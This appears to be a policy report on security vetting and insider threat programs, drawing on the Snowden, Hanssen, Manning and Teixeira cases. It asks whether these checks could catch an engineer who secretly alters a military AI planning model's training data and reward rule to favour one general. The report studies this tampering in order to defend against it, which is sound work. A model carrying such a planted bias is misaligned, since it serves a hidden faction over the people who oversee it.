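The House Intelligence Committee portrayed Snowden as a habitual liar with a workplace grievance. It pointed out that he began the bulk copying a few weeks after a manager rebuked him over an angry email. Snowden has said his breaking point was the Director of National Intelligence's testimony to Congress in March 2013, but the copying had begun eight months earlier, so the timing supports the committee's account on this point.

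Other parts of the committee's account of Snowden are less well supported. To protect a possible trial, the committee did not interview Snowden or the colleagues and supervisors who had worked with him at the NSA. It spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The committee says he never earned a high school equivalency diploma. In a footnote, it mentions that an associate of his claims to have seen official records that he passed the test in 2004, but it responds that Snowden wrote in 2006 that he had no diploma of any kind.

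Snowden told the European Parliament that he had raised concerns with more than ten officials before he leaked, but the committee found no evidence of it. He argued that a contractor had no safe way to report such concerns. The committee replied that the law let contractors go to Congress, but conceded that the law did not explicitly prohibit reprisals.

Snowden's defenders object more to the judgement than to the employment history. In Intel Today's *Declassified Report on Snowden Disclosures* (2016), Ray McGovern, a former CIA analyst, argues that Snowden kept his oath to defend the Constitution, and rejects the suggestion that he was a Russian spy. If McGovern is right about the motive, the case is harder for screeners, because Snowden could truthfully have told any of them that he was loyal to the United States. The planning model's engineer might likewise say that he is loyal to his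 general.

### What better screening could have found

Better screening could have found Snowden's record of poor conduct. The NSA would have learned about the CIA's entry in 2009 if the alert in Scattered Castles had worked. Competent reinvestigators would have contacted his CIA supervisors in 2011. An adjudicator would then have seen disobedience, repeated warnings and an altered computer program, and could have denied him a clearance under the guidelines on personal conduct and information technology, which alone might have prevented the leak.

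No one has produced evidence that Snowden meant to leak anything in 2005, and screening could not have found an intention he did not yet have. A colleague from his years at Dell before Hawaii recalled him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, but many people who held that view never copied any files. He passed the test in early 2012, only months before he began copying files, so either the test missed a plan he already had or he made the plan afterwards.

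Snowden's file described a difficult employee, but most difficult employees never leak, so an agency that denied him access because of his conduct would have been right partly by luck. An engineer planning to tamper with a model could easily have a better record than Snowden's, particularly if he wanted to keep his job long enough to finish.

PERSEREC's data give a rough idea of how often people form the intention to spy after they are cleared. Of the 209 people Herbig studied, 138 held a clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. Among those who began in 1990 or later, 37 of 67 held a clearance. People may start spying some time after they first think of it, so the number who formed the intention after clearance could be lower than 138.

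Some insiders clearly developed their motives after they first applied, so no investigator could have found those motives at the time. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, was 59 and working as a contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in Hawaii in 2011. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information. He disguised her name on his disclosure forms by making it masculine. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, took classified papers with him in 1989 because he resented the terms of his retirement.

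Other spies sought sensitive jobs after a foreign service had recruited them. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn around 1978 and told him to find work with access to secrets. He became an analyst at the State Department, and the couple spied for about 30 years without pay. Before their recruitment they had grown marijuana at home and made illegal trips to Cuba, so a determined investigator might have found warning signs.

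Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, would have been harder to catch. In 1985 she and Marta Velazquez, the friend who had recruited her, travelled to Cuba for training by way of Madrid and Prague. Cuban agents had supplied them with false passports, so records of travel under their own names would have shown only a trip to Spain. The Cubans also gave them practice polygraph tests.

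Whether screening can identify an AI engineer as a threat depends largely on when his conflicting loyalty began. If a foreign service sends him to apply for the job, screening may find him, although his handlers will have helped him hide. If he comes to admire a general during two years of work on that general's plans, he will have passed screening honestly because he did not yet have that loyalty.

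### Whether a polygraph test would help

A polygraph records changes in heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner looks for signs of deception in the charts. It seems to offer a way to uncover secrets that have left no record, which the guidelines lack.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council review that paid particular attention to security screening, described the evidence on polygraph accuracy as "scanty and scientifically weak". It did not rule out screening, but said the choice depends on how one weighs the chance of deterring or detecting spies and saboteurs against the harm of accusing innocent people and losing good staff. An agency could reasonably accept more false accusations to protect nuclear weapons than to protect a payroll system.

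The council's accuracy estimates are harder to apply to people who use countermeasures, because they are based on people who had not been trained to beat the polygraph. The Montes and Velazquez cases show that a foreign intelligence service may provide such training. An engineer acting alone would have less help but could still read about countermeasures.

The polygraph has had successes. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994 and did not pass a routine test in October 1995. That prompted an investigation of his travel and finances, and he was arrested 13 months after the test. One case doesn't show how accurate the test is, because it leaves out the spies who passed and the loyal staff who failed. But it suggests the test can be useful when investigators treat a bad result as a reason to look for other evidence.

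Since 2003, government policy has moved some way towards that use. Under SEAD 4, agencies may not act against a person because of an examiner's reading of the charts unless they have other significant information. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) listed options for Congress that ranged from expanding the department's screening to abolishing it, and included funding more research into whether the test works. Agencies kept the polygraph, and the current version of the directive on its use dates from September 2020.

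Detecting an engineer's loyalty to a general's faction may depend more on the wording of the polygraph questions than on the machine. An examiner who asks about foreign intelligence services, espionage and terrorism will hear truthful denials. The examiner would have to ask about the general, but questions about loyalty to particular leaders would introduce a political test.

### Why a good screen still flags mostly loyal engineers

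Even a screen that worked well would flag far more loyal engineers than disloyal ones, because the base rate (the share of engineers who intend to betray a trust) is presumably very low. The screen might catch most of the disloyal engineers and wrongly flag only a small percentage of the loyal ones, but there are so many loyal engineers that most of the suspects would be innocent.

Suppose 5,000 engineers apply for work on military models and two of them are disloyal. The screen, which might be a polygraph test, an adjudicator's review of the file or both, catches 80 percent of disloyal applicants and wrongly flags 15 percent of loyal ones. These figures are invented, and 80 percent is generous because disloyalty leaves so little evidence.

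On average, the screen will flag 1.6 of the two disloyal engineers (80 percent of 2) and about 750 of the loyal ones (15 percent of 4,998). Each of these roughly 751 people has about a 1 in 470 chance of being disloyal. If an agency treated every flag as a doubt and resolved it in favour of national security, it would turn away 15 percent of its applicants, nearly all of them loyal. There would still be a 36 percent chance that at least one of the two disloyal engineers had got through.

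The agency might add a second screen of the same quality and pursue only people whom both screens flag. The chance that both screens catch a given disloyal engineer is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. The chance that both wrongly flag a given loyal one is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percent. About 114 people remain, a much more manageable number, and about 1 in 89 of them is disloyal. But the agency has only a 41 percent chance (0.64 × 0.64) of catching both disloyal engineers, so the chance that at least one escapes rises to 59 percent.

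It could instead pursue anyone either screen flags, or use a single screen with a stricter threshold. The last row of the table shows the single stricter screen, assuming it catches 30 percent of disloyal engineers and wrongly flags 1 percent of loyal ones.

| Whom the agency pursues | People flagged | Disloyal engineers among them, on average | Chance that at least one escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
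| Anyone whom a single screen flags | 751 | 1.6 | 36% |
| Only those whom both screens flag | 114 | 1.3 | 59% |
| Anyone whom either screen flags | 1,389 | 1.9 | 8% |
| Anyone whom a single, stricter screen flags | 51 | 0.6 | 91% |

No row in the table has both a short list of suspects and a small chance of missing a real threat. An agency can choose to flag fewer innocent engineers or to miss fewer threats, but to do both it needs a more accurate screen or a new kind of evidence.

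The arithmetic assumes that each disloyal engineer has the same chance of being caught, that catching one does not help to catch the other, and that the second screen makes its mistakes independently of the first. In practice the two screens would probably share some mistakes. A nervous but loyal engineer might do badly in both an interview and a polygraph test, and a practised liar might do well in both. If the screens always agreed, the second would add nothing, and the agency would be back to 751 suspects and a 36 percent chance of missing at least one disloyal engineer.

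The calculation also assumes that both engineers are already disloyal when they apply. If one of them becomes disloyal only a year later, he is certain to get through, however good the screen is.

Vetting is more manageable when fewer people need it. In the earlier example of four AI suppliers, 184 uncleared people had enough power over a model to justify an investigation. At the same base rate, there would be about a 7 percent chance that at least one of them was disloyal, and a single screen would flag about 28. An agency could look closely at 28 people and speak to all their former supervisors, which nobody did with Snowden. But the former supervisors of an engineer who was privately loyal to a general might have nothing bad to report.

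## Checking a cleared engineer year after year

Screening at the start cannot find a loyalty that forms later, so the government keeps checking people after it has cleared them. If the planning model's engineer came to admire the general in his third year on the project, later checks would have to detect the change. Such checks failed to catch Robert Hanssen for two decades. He joined the FBI in January 1976, began spying for Moscow in November 1979, and was still spying in February 2001, two months before he was due to retire.

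The main public account of the case is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The office's investigators interviewed Hanssen at length and had access to FBI and CIA files, but most of their findings remain classified.

### Hanssen's three periods of spying

Hanssen looked like a good recruit. He had an MBA, had qualified as an accountant and had served in the Chicago police. The FBI's background investigation found no sign that he would become a spy. The inspector general later concluded that he already had low self-esteem and a fascination with espionage when he applied, but neither came to light.

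Eight months after the FBI moved Robert Hanssen to a counterintelligence squad in New York, he offered his services to the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence agency. It paid him at least $21,000 over the next year and a half. In the spring of 1981 his wife, Bonnie, found him in the basement with a message from the GRU. He played down what he had done, confessed to a priest and stopped spying. The FBI learned of this first period of spying only when he told agents about it after his arrest.

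In October 1985 Hanssen wrote anonymously to the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service. Within two months he had told it that two of its officers, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, were secretly working for the FBI. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames had already betrayed both men, and the Soviets executed them. Over six years Hanssen handed over thousands of pages, including American plans for nuclear war, for at least $500,000 in cash and three diamonds. He stopped in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new hunt for a mole.

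In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent. The Russians took it for a provocation and protested. The FBI opened an investigation but never identified him, and he followed its progress on the bureau's computers. In 1999, deep in debt, he went back to the KGB's successor, hoping to earn about $100,000. He was then the FBI's liaison at a State Department office, where for six years nobody supervised him or evaluated his work.

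### The checks that missed him

The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test. After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in its National Security Division asked for random tests, but the most senior officials refused, largely because they feared false positives that would cast suspicion on loyal agents. That fear was reasonable, and a test might not have caught Hanssen, but without a testing program he never had to consider the risk of taking one.

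The FBI also did not ask him for a detailed statement of his finances. He hid cash in a gym bag at home, sometimes up to $100,000, and deposited much of the KGB's money in a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. If anyone asked about his spending, he credited family wealth and good investments. In August 1991 he bought a Mercedes for a stripper he was seeing. Time magazine reported that he registered it in her name but at his home address, so a search of a commercial vehicle database would have found it.

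FBI employees were supposed to undergo a reinvestigation every five years. Hanssen had only one, in 1996, his twentieth year in the job. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), the work of a panel under the former FBI director William Webster, describes what the investigators heard and ignored:

- A supervisor said that Hanssen was in the "doghouse" with a senior official over an issue related to a foreign intelligence service. The investigator did not ask what the issue was.
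- A reference mentioned that Hanssen was friends with a Soviet defector. Nobody asked about his foreign contacts.
- Two references said that his children had college scholarships, another that his wife's family was rich and helped the couple, and a fourth that he had money troubles. Nobody tried to establish his true position.

The system made such carelessness likely, because the investigators who did the interviews could not see Hanssen's personnel file, security file or credit reports, and they spoke mainly to people he had named. A security officer interviewed Hanssen separately but did not ask about his finances. Hanssen told the Webster panel that his reinvestigations were "fine, adequate", but not enough to stop him.

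The best warning about Robert Hanssen came from his family. In August 1990 his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife, Bonnie, had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men remember the conversation differently, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General believes the supervisor heard enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the report, partly because no rule required him to pass it on, and the FBI had no central office to collect such reports. Hanssen kept spying for the KGB for another 16 months.

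His computer use was even more revealing. He could search the FBI's main case database from the State Department, and he ran thousands of searches his job did not require. He looked for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages, to see whether anyone suspected him. The database logged searches, but the FBI reviewed such logs only after an allegation. When technicians found password-breaking software on his computer, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and nobody punished him. The inspector general concluded that an audit of his searches would have marked him as worth investigating.

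None of these checks led to his arrest. In late 2000, after years of pursuing an innocent CIA officer, the FBI received information that identified Hanssen as the mole. The inspector general's public summary does not name the source, but it recommends recruiting more officers of hostile services who might know of spies inside American agencies. The FBI lured Hanssen back to headquarters with a senior post in computer security so that it could watch him. On 12 February 2001 its agents found $50,000 waiting for him at a drop site. They arrested him six days later, after he left a package at another site.

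An engineer who altered a model on his own initiative would have no handler who could expose him, so he would be caught only if the checks worked or someone noticed the change.

### What the FBI changed after the arrest

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found significant but uneven improvement. The number of people subject to periodic or random polygraph tests rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005. In 2006 about 10,000 employees had to file financial disclosure forms, and the FBI hoped to cover all 19,000 with access to the most sensitive intelligence by 2008.

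In December 2004, new national standards dropped routine interviews with references and neighbours from reinvestigations unless other information raised a concern. The FBI adopted the standards in March 2005 to reduce its backlog. The inspector general had no basis for calling them unreasonable, but still wanted the FBI to interview spouses and any relatives who worked at the bureau.

Soon after the new arrangements began, Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI intelligence analyst, printed or downloaded 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines over three and a half months, and he sent them to current and former officials there. He searched the case database every day for material he had no need to see. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General knew of no evidence that he had received significant sums, so a review of his finances might have found nothing. A fellow analyst reported in November 2004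 that he might be misusing the database, but the FBI did not audit his searches until the following summer. His activities then quickly became apparent, and the FBI arrested him in September 2005.

A competent review of Hanssen's bank accounts would probably have caught him, while Aragoncillo left traces mainly in his computer use and his colleagues' memories. An engineer whom no outsider was paying would be more like Aragoncillo, except that the engineer would have good reason to open the files he altered.

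### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Even a thorough reinvestigation every five years leaves a long gap, since someone who starts spying just after one has nearly five years before the next. Continuous evaluation narrowed the gap by running automated record checks between reinvestigations. Continuous vetting replaces the reinvestigations altogether. In January 2021 the Director of National Intelligence and the acting head of OPM set out a phased plan for the change.

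The automated checks compare enrolled people with several kinds of record:

- arrests and other criminal records
- terrorism watch lists
- credit files
- banks' reports of large cash transactions and suspicious activity
- foreign travel
- public records, such as bankruptcies and court judgments
- earlier decisions about the person's clearance.

A match produces an alert, but no one loses a clearance because of an alert alone. Staff first confirm that the record belongs to the right person, contains new information and is serious enough to pursue. An investigator may then obtain a police report, or ask the clearance holder to explain a debt. If the concern remains, an adjudicator weighs it against the same thirteen guidelines that apply to new applicants. The agency can close the matter, keep the person under closer review, suspend access or start to revoke the clearance.

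Arrest checks have lagged for contractors. In February, DCSA (2026) announced that it is extending the FBI's Rap Back service to the wider contractor workforce after a pilot. The FBI keeps a person's fingerprints and notifies DCSA as soon as that person's criminal record changes. Enrolment was to begin on 1 April 2026 with people whose fingerprints had reached DCSA since May 2018. People whose prints the FBI has held since June 2010 come next. Those with no prints on file have no enrolment date yet, and their employers may have to pay for fingerprinting.

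DCSA retired its periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, but it will finish any reinvestigations that agencies had already ordered. Clearance holders must still update their questionnaire every five years.

Continuous vetting should find an arrest or an unpaid debt much sooner than a reinvestigation would. It is less likely to find a remark like the one about the "doghouse", because no database records it. An investigator who follows up an alert may speak to colleagues, but someone who never triggers an alert may go for years without anyone asking his colleagues about him. Losing these interviews matters less than it might seem, because the 2004 standards had already removed many of them and the FBI ignored the best answers it got about Hanssen. The loss matters more for an engineer whose behavior doesn't show up in the databases.

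### What clearance holders must report about themselves

Continuous vetting also relies on what people report about themselves. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that the reporting directive took effect in June 2017 and applies to people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position.

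Clearance holders need approval before they travel abroad on their own time. They have five days after returning to report an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico, according to *Attention Security Managers and FSOs*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. They must report any contact with a foreigner in which they exchange personal information, and any continuing association with one that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy. They must also report arrests and serious debts. People with Top Secret access must report unusual gains of $10,000 or more.

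According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, more than a million cleared employees work at 12,000 contractor facilities, and entering reports of thousands of foreign trips one by one is difficult. The Department of Defense therefore gave contractors extra time, until August 2022, to start reporting travel.

The duty to report helps investigators even when people break it. A spy will not report his payments, and Benjamin Bishop, the contractor who gave secrets to his Chinese lover, disguised her name on his forms. But if travel records show a trip that a clearance holder never declared, investigators can ask why he hid it, and the concealment can count against him, like a lie on Standard Form 86.

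A private preference for an American general is not on the list. The engineer could comply with every reporting duty and never mention it.

### Enrolment, alerts and delays by mid-2026

Because national security personnel were already enrolled by January 2025, recent growth has come mostly from other federal jobs. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives figures up to June 2026. The number of alerts comes from *Personnel Vetting* (2026), GAO director Alissa Czyz's February testimony to a House subcommittee.

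| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment in continuous vetting, whole workforce | 72% (July–September 2025) | 78% (April–June 2026) |
| Enrolment, non-sensitive public trust jobs | 27% (July–September 2025) | 54% (April–June 2026) |
| Alerts needing review, per quarter | About 30,000 (fiscal year 2023) | Over 100,000 (April–June 2025) |
| DCSA's inventory of investigations | 101,000 (January–March 2026) | 121,000 (April–June 2026) |
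| Average time to vet a new person for a high-risk job, fastest 90% of cases | 206 days (January–March 2025) | 148 days (January–March 2026) |

New engineers now wait much less than a year ago, though the target is 75 days. The council expects low-risk staff to start enrolling in 2027 and the whole workforce to be covered by September 2028. It rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor" because delays in improving continuous vetting limit its effectiveness.

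More alerts mean more work, though not necessarily more misconduct, since more people are now enrolled. The Performance Accountability Council names follow-up of alerts as one reason DCSA's inventory grew in spring 2026, and warns that the increase could slow investigations again.

Much of the delay comes from a computer system, National Background Investigation Services. The Department of Defense began developing it in 2016, after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people from OPM, and expected to finish in 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz judged this cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because the programme had not identified which tasks could delay the whole project or analysed the risk of delay.

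In the meantime, continuous vetting runs on older systems. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed for its 2025 study said delays to the new system had disrupted their move to continuous vetting. At least 46 percent of the new system's milestones in the reform plan slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

The council's report does not give the share of alerts that prove valid, lead to a suspension or end in revocation, and it does not separate alerts about debts or drunk driving from those that suggest espionage. Without such figures, outsiders cannot judge how well continuous vetting finds disloyal people. Even a high revocation rate would not show that it finds them, since almost all the people who lost their clearances could have lost them over money or alcohol problems. As with screening, most of the people the checks flag are presumably loyal.

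### What today's checks would have raised about Hanssen

The Hanssen case allows a rough test of the new system because investigators later reconstructed much of what he did with his money. The table applies today's checks as if they had been in place throughout his career.

| Date | Fact | Would today's checks have raised it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–81 | At least $21,000 in cash from the GRU | Probably not, unless he banked it in large amounts |
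| Late 1980s | Deposits of KGB cash in his own account | Probably, if the bank reported them |
| 1990 | $5,000 in a dresser drawer | No, because only his family knew |
| 1991 | A Mercedes in another person's name | Perhaps, if someone searched by his address |
| Late 1990s | Heavy credit card, car and bank debts | Perhaps, especially if he missed payments |
| 1995–2001 | Searches for his own name in FBI files | No, because finding these takes an audit of computer use |

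The first likely alert therefore comes in the late 1980s, at least five years after he began spying. By then he had given the KGB the names of Motorin and Martynov. An alert at that point could still have prevented much damage, including most of his third period of spying and perhaps some of his second.

Whether a financial check would have exposed Hanssen would have depended on the follow-up. He was an accountant with a plausible story about family money, and part of it later became true when his mother gave him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s. An investigator who accepted his word, as those in 1996 might have, would have closed the case. An investigator who asked for bank statements would have found far more cash than family money could explain. Financial records did help expose Ames, though CIA investigators already had reason to look at him. They found $1.3 million from unexplained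 sources, with the help of reports on three large cash transactions.

Today's checks might also have deterred Hanssen. He told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and that a meaningful financial disclosure programme would have been the strongest deterrent. A convicted spy's word is weak evidence, but his conduct partly supports it, since he stopped in 1991 just as a new mole hunt made spying more dangerous. But a spy who knows that bank deposits are monitored can keep the money as cash.

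Hanssen told the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs that he would have gone to the FBI's employee assistance programme for financial advice if he had been sure of confidentiality. If a credit alert had led a manager to notice his debts in 1998 and offer help, he might have had less reason to return to the Russians a year later.

### What record an altered model would leave

Suppose the planning model's engineer has a Top Secret clearance and every part of continuous vetting works. One afternoon in his third year, without being paid or telling anyone, he adds examples to the training data and changes a reward rule so that the model favors the general's requests when the decision is close.

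None of the databases would change. The police would have no reason to arrest him, his credit file would look the same, and his bank would see only his salary. He would have no foreign travel or foreign contacts to declare. He could update his questionnaire honestly two years later and keep his clearance.

His act would leave a record only in his employer's development systems, which might hold the earlier version of the reward rule, the date of the change, the account that made it and the name of any colleague who approved it. Continuous vetting does not collect these records. Even if it did, an adjudicator used to reviewing debts and arrests would need an AI specialist to explain whether the change was suspicious or routine.

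The checks would be more useful if a foreign service were paying the engineer or asking him to meet a handler abroad, since either could produce an alert. But Herbig's figures show that many insiders spy without being paid.

Repeated checks also work best against repeated acts. Suppose, for illustration, that the checks have a 10 percent chance of finding something in each year of active spying. Hanssen was active for about nine years in total, so the chance of at least one alert would have been about 61 percent (1 − 0.9⁹). The engineer needs only one afternoon, and nothing he does in it creates a record that the checks cover, so his chance of triggering an alert is close to zero however long he stays in the job.

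After Hanssen's arrest, the inspector general recommended that people with unusually broad access to sensitive information face closer scrutiny, such as more frequent polygraph tests and more detailed financial disclosure. An agency could apply the same principle to engineers with unusual power over a model. It would learn a lot about their finances this way, but it would not learn what they had changed in the training data.

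Removing an engineer does not undo his work either. If he lost his clearance a year later because of an alert about an unrelated debt, the model would still favour the general, and nobody would have a reason to connect the debt with the tanker aircraft.

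## Watching conduct at work and getting colleagues to report

The employer's development systems would record the engineer's changes. Continuous vetting does not read those records, but an insider threat program can. Its staff combine them with personnel and security files and rely on colleagues to report conduct that computers would not detect. The government ordered these programs after Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents. Several of her superiors had reason to worry about her before the leak.

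### The warnings about Manning

Lieutenant General Robert Caslen led the Army's investigation of the Manning case. Alexa O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6* (2012) collects press reports and hearing records about what his team found. Much of this material comes from unnamed military officials, so the details are less certain than those in the official reviews of Hanssen and Snowden.

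While Manning was at Fort Drum, New York, her direct supervisor warned that she had thrown chairs at colleagues and shouted at higher-ranking soldiers. He and a mental health specialist advised against sending her to Iraq. Her commanders sent her anyway because the unit was short of intelligence analysts. They hoped to deal with her discipline in Iraq, but once there, each assumed that somebody else was doing it.

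Manning's lawyers expected the supervisor to testify that every month he had raised the question of discharging her, and that during the deployment he had found her curled up in a conference room, rocking back and forth. He invoked his right not to incriminate himself, so nobody questioned him about this at the pretrial hearing. The Army had also appointed him a security representative for the secure room where she worked. The lawyers said he never carried out the duties of that post, which included starting adverse reports on people's clearances.

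These signs showed that Manning was in distress, but none pointed to WikiLeaks, and most soldiers in distress never leak anything. The investigators did not fault the Army for recruiting her or giving her a clearance, and thought something had happened in her personal life after she joined. Still, a formal report might have led security officials to take her off classified work until she had received help.

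Technical limits were weak too. Manning copied the documents onto rewritable media, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Inside the Ring*. Caslen sent a letter to the captain in charge of the brigade's information security for failing to ensure that the secure room was properly certified. The captain had said in a sworn statement that he and his colleagues were "given just enough knowledge to screw things up". The Army took action against 15 people, and a board demoted the master sergeant in charge of the section for failing to deal with Manning's problems.

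The Army updated a 17-year-old rulebook on espionage in October 2010, according to WUSF's *Army Revises Official Rulebook For Intelligence Officers* (2010). Soldiers now had to alert the authorities if they suspected someone of leaking classified information to the media, and the Army had to set up a central system for collecting such reports.

### The executive order of 2011

The White House extended the idea to the whole government, on the advice of a committee formed after the WikiLeaks disclosures. *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), which President Obama signed that October, requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run an insider threat program, assess its own compliance each year and name a senior official to oversee the networks' protection. A task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence had a year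 to write binding minimum standards.

The White House issued its *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* in November 2012. By then Snowden had been copying documents in bulk at the NSA for four months. A later GAO audit, reported by Homeland Security Today, found that the Department of Defense had a mixed record of carrying out the reforms.

Officials designed these reforms mainly to stop leaks. According to *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures*, the committee that oversaw them chose five priorities in 2012: removable media, anonymity, insider threat programs, access control and auditing. The Department of Defense also set up a team to prevent and deter unauthorised disclosures, and asked RAND to assess its work. The executive order is a little broader. It requires the task force to deal with "insider threats, including" the disclosure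 of classified information, so an agency could reasonably treat the secret retraining of a military model as an insider threat too, although the order doesn't require it to.

### How an insider threat program runs

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains the 26 minimum standards that agencies must meet. Each agency sets up an office with its own staff and trains its workforce to recognise and report warning signs. The office also gets access to other departments' records. Security staff provide clearance files and sometimes the alerts from continuous evaluation. Personnel staff provide appraisals, disciplinary records and travel claims, and the IT department provides logs. Some programs may add outside sources such as border-crossing records and credit reports.

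Analysts combine these records because one can explain another. Suppose a log shows that a technician opened 300 files at two in the morning. If his personnel file shows that he works nights moving files between servers, the analyst may not need to look further. But if it shows that he has just lost a promotion, and border records show a foreign trip he never reported, the analyst has grounds to ask more questions.

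User activity monitoring supplies the most detailed records. The task force requires monitoring software on every computer that holds or can reach national security information. The software must log keystrokes, capture the content of emails and chats, take screenshots, and track files when users rename or move them. It must also let analysts set triggers, rules that raise an alert when a user takes a specified action. Ordinary audit logs also record some activity, such as log-ins, printing and changes to files, but do not capture keystrokes or screens.

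The monitoring requirement covers all classified systems, plus unclassified systems with information about weapons or military operations. It would therefore apply to an integrator's engineer who tunes the planning model on a classified network, but probably not to an engineer who trains the general model on his firm's own unclassified computers.

Agencies often use a network that another agency runs. The two agencies then need a written agreement on who monitors it and who sees the results. The task force encourages the agency using the network to get as much direct access to the results as it can, because it knows its own staff and work better than the network's owner does.

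#### The duty on cleared contractors

Executive Order 13587 also covers contractors who use the government's classified networks. DCSA's *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry* warned companies that they would have to run their own programs. Since May 2016, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual has required cleared contractors to maintain insider threat programs that are consistent with the national policy.

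The National Insider Threat Task Force tells agencies to agree with the departments that supervise contractors on who will monitor contractors' staff, who will combine the records and how the parties will respond to a concern. With a planning model, for example, the AI firm might hold the log of changes to the reward rule, the integrator might hold the engineer's disciplinary record, and the military unit might be the only one to notice that the general keeps getting his tankers. Unless they have agreed in advance to combine this information, each will see only its own part, which will look fairly ordinary.

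### What Teixeira's unit knew

In 2022, more than ten years after the order, Jack Teixeira was maintaining computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had held a Top Secret clearance since June 2021. His job required access to a Top Secret network, which also let him read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes what the people around him saw.

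| Date | What colleagues saw | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira reading intelligence on Top Secret websites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| 15 September 2022 | Teixeira reading intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop his research, and wrote a memo |
| 25 October 2022 | Teixeira using what seemed to be secret information in detailed questions and answers at a briefing | Ordered him to "cease and desist", and wrote a memo |
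| 30 January 2023 | Teixeira reading intelligence in spite of the orders | Wrote a memo and told senior members of the squadron |

In September nobody checked what was on the note or whether he had shredded it. In October he claimed the information was also available from open sources, but his superiors doubted this. Nobody approached security officials until after the fourth incident. The officials received a heavily toned-down account without the memos and did not investigate.

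Teixeira had been posting secrets on Discord, a chat platform, since about February 2022. At first he typed them out as text, and around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, and he pleaded guilty the following year. A full report after the sticky note could have stopped him about seven months before his arrest, but even a perfect response to the first incident would have come about five months after he started posting.

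The inspector general concluded that three people in Teixeira's unit understood their duty to report but intentionally failed to report in full. They feared that security officials might "overreact".

Other weaknesses made the leak easier. Managers encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand the mission, but this made the rule that people should see only what their work requires less clear. On some nights a three-person crew was alone in the secure building, mainly to watch the air conditioning and answer the phones. Nobody controlled the printers, so a member of the night shift could print large numbers of secret documents unnoticed. The national standards had called for monitoring on classified networks more than ten years earlier.

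The Air Force had a central insider threat team, which it calls a hub, with access to the kinds of records the task force recommends. A concern had to pass from the airman to the wing's information protection office, and then to a liaison at the major command, before it reached the hub. The wing had received a favourable clearance decision for Teixeira without the negative information from his background check. The inspector general thought that Teixeira's unit might have acted sooner if it had known about that information.

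#### Punishments and later guidance

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, ranging from staff sergeant to colonel, over the Discord leaks between September and December 2023, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*. Some lost their positions and others received nonjudicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a trial. The Army also disciplined 15 people after Manning's leaks.

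Inspectors recommended clearer roles for the unit's security staff and another inspection within a year. Members of the unit suggested restrictions on printing and more security staff at night. In September 2024 the National Insider Threat Task Force reissued its guidance for all agencies. The task force expects each agency to set written thresholds for referring concerns directly to the insider threat program, and to make sure staff in the relevant offices know them. Under a threshold such as "any further incident after a warning", Teixeira's supervisors would have had to refer him by October 2022, when he ignored the warning he received in September.

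### Why the reports stopped at the supervisor

In the Teixeira, Manning, Hanssen and Aragoncillo cases, the first person to notice something reported it, but the people who received the report failed to act on it or pass it on properly. Teixeira's co-workers told his supervisor after each incident, and the reports then stalled. Manning's supervisor warned his superiors. Hanssen's brother-in-law told a supervisor in Chicago, and a fellow analyst reported Aragoncillo months before the FBI audited his searches.

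The best evidence on why this happens comes from the Air Force Inspector General's *Directed Inspection on 102 ISRG, Otis ANGB MA* (2023). In the month after the arrest, inspectors asked 199 people from Teixeira's wing and related units about security there. The inspectors recorded opinions without checking their accuracy.

One reason was that members trusted each other. They had worked together for years, and some called the unit their family. They assumed that anyone they recognized inside the secure building had a clearance and a reason to be there. On average, full-time members rated their surprise at the leak at 8 out of 10.

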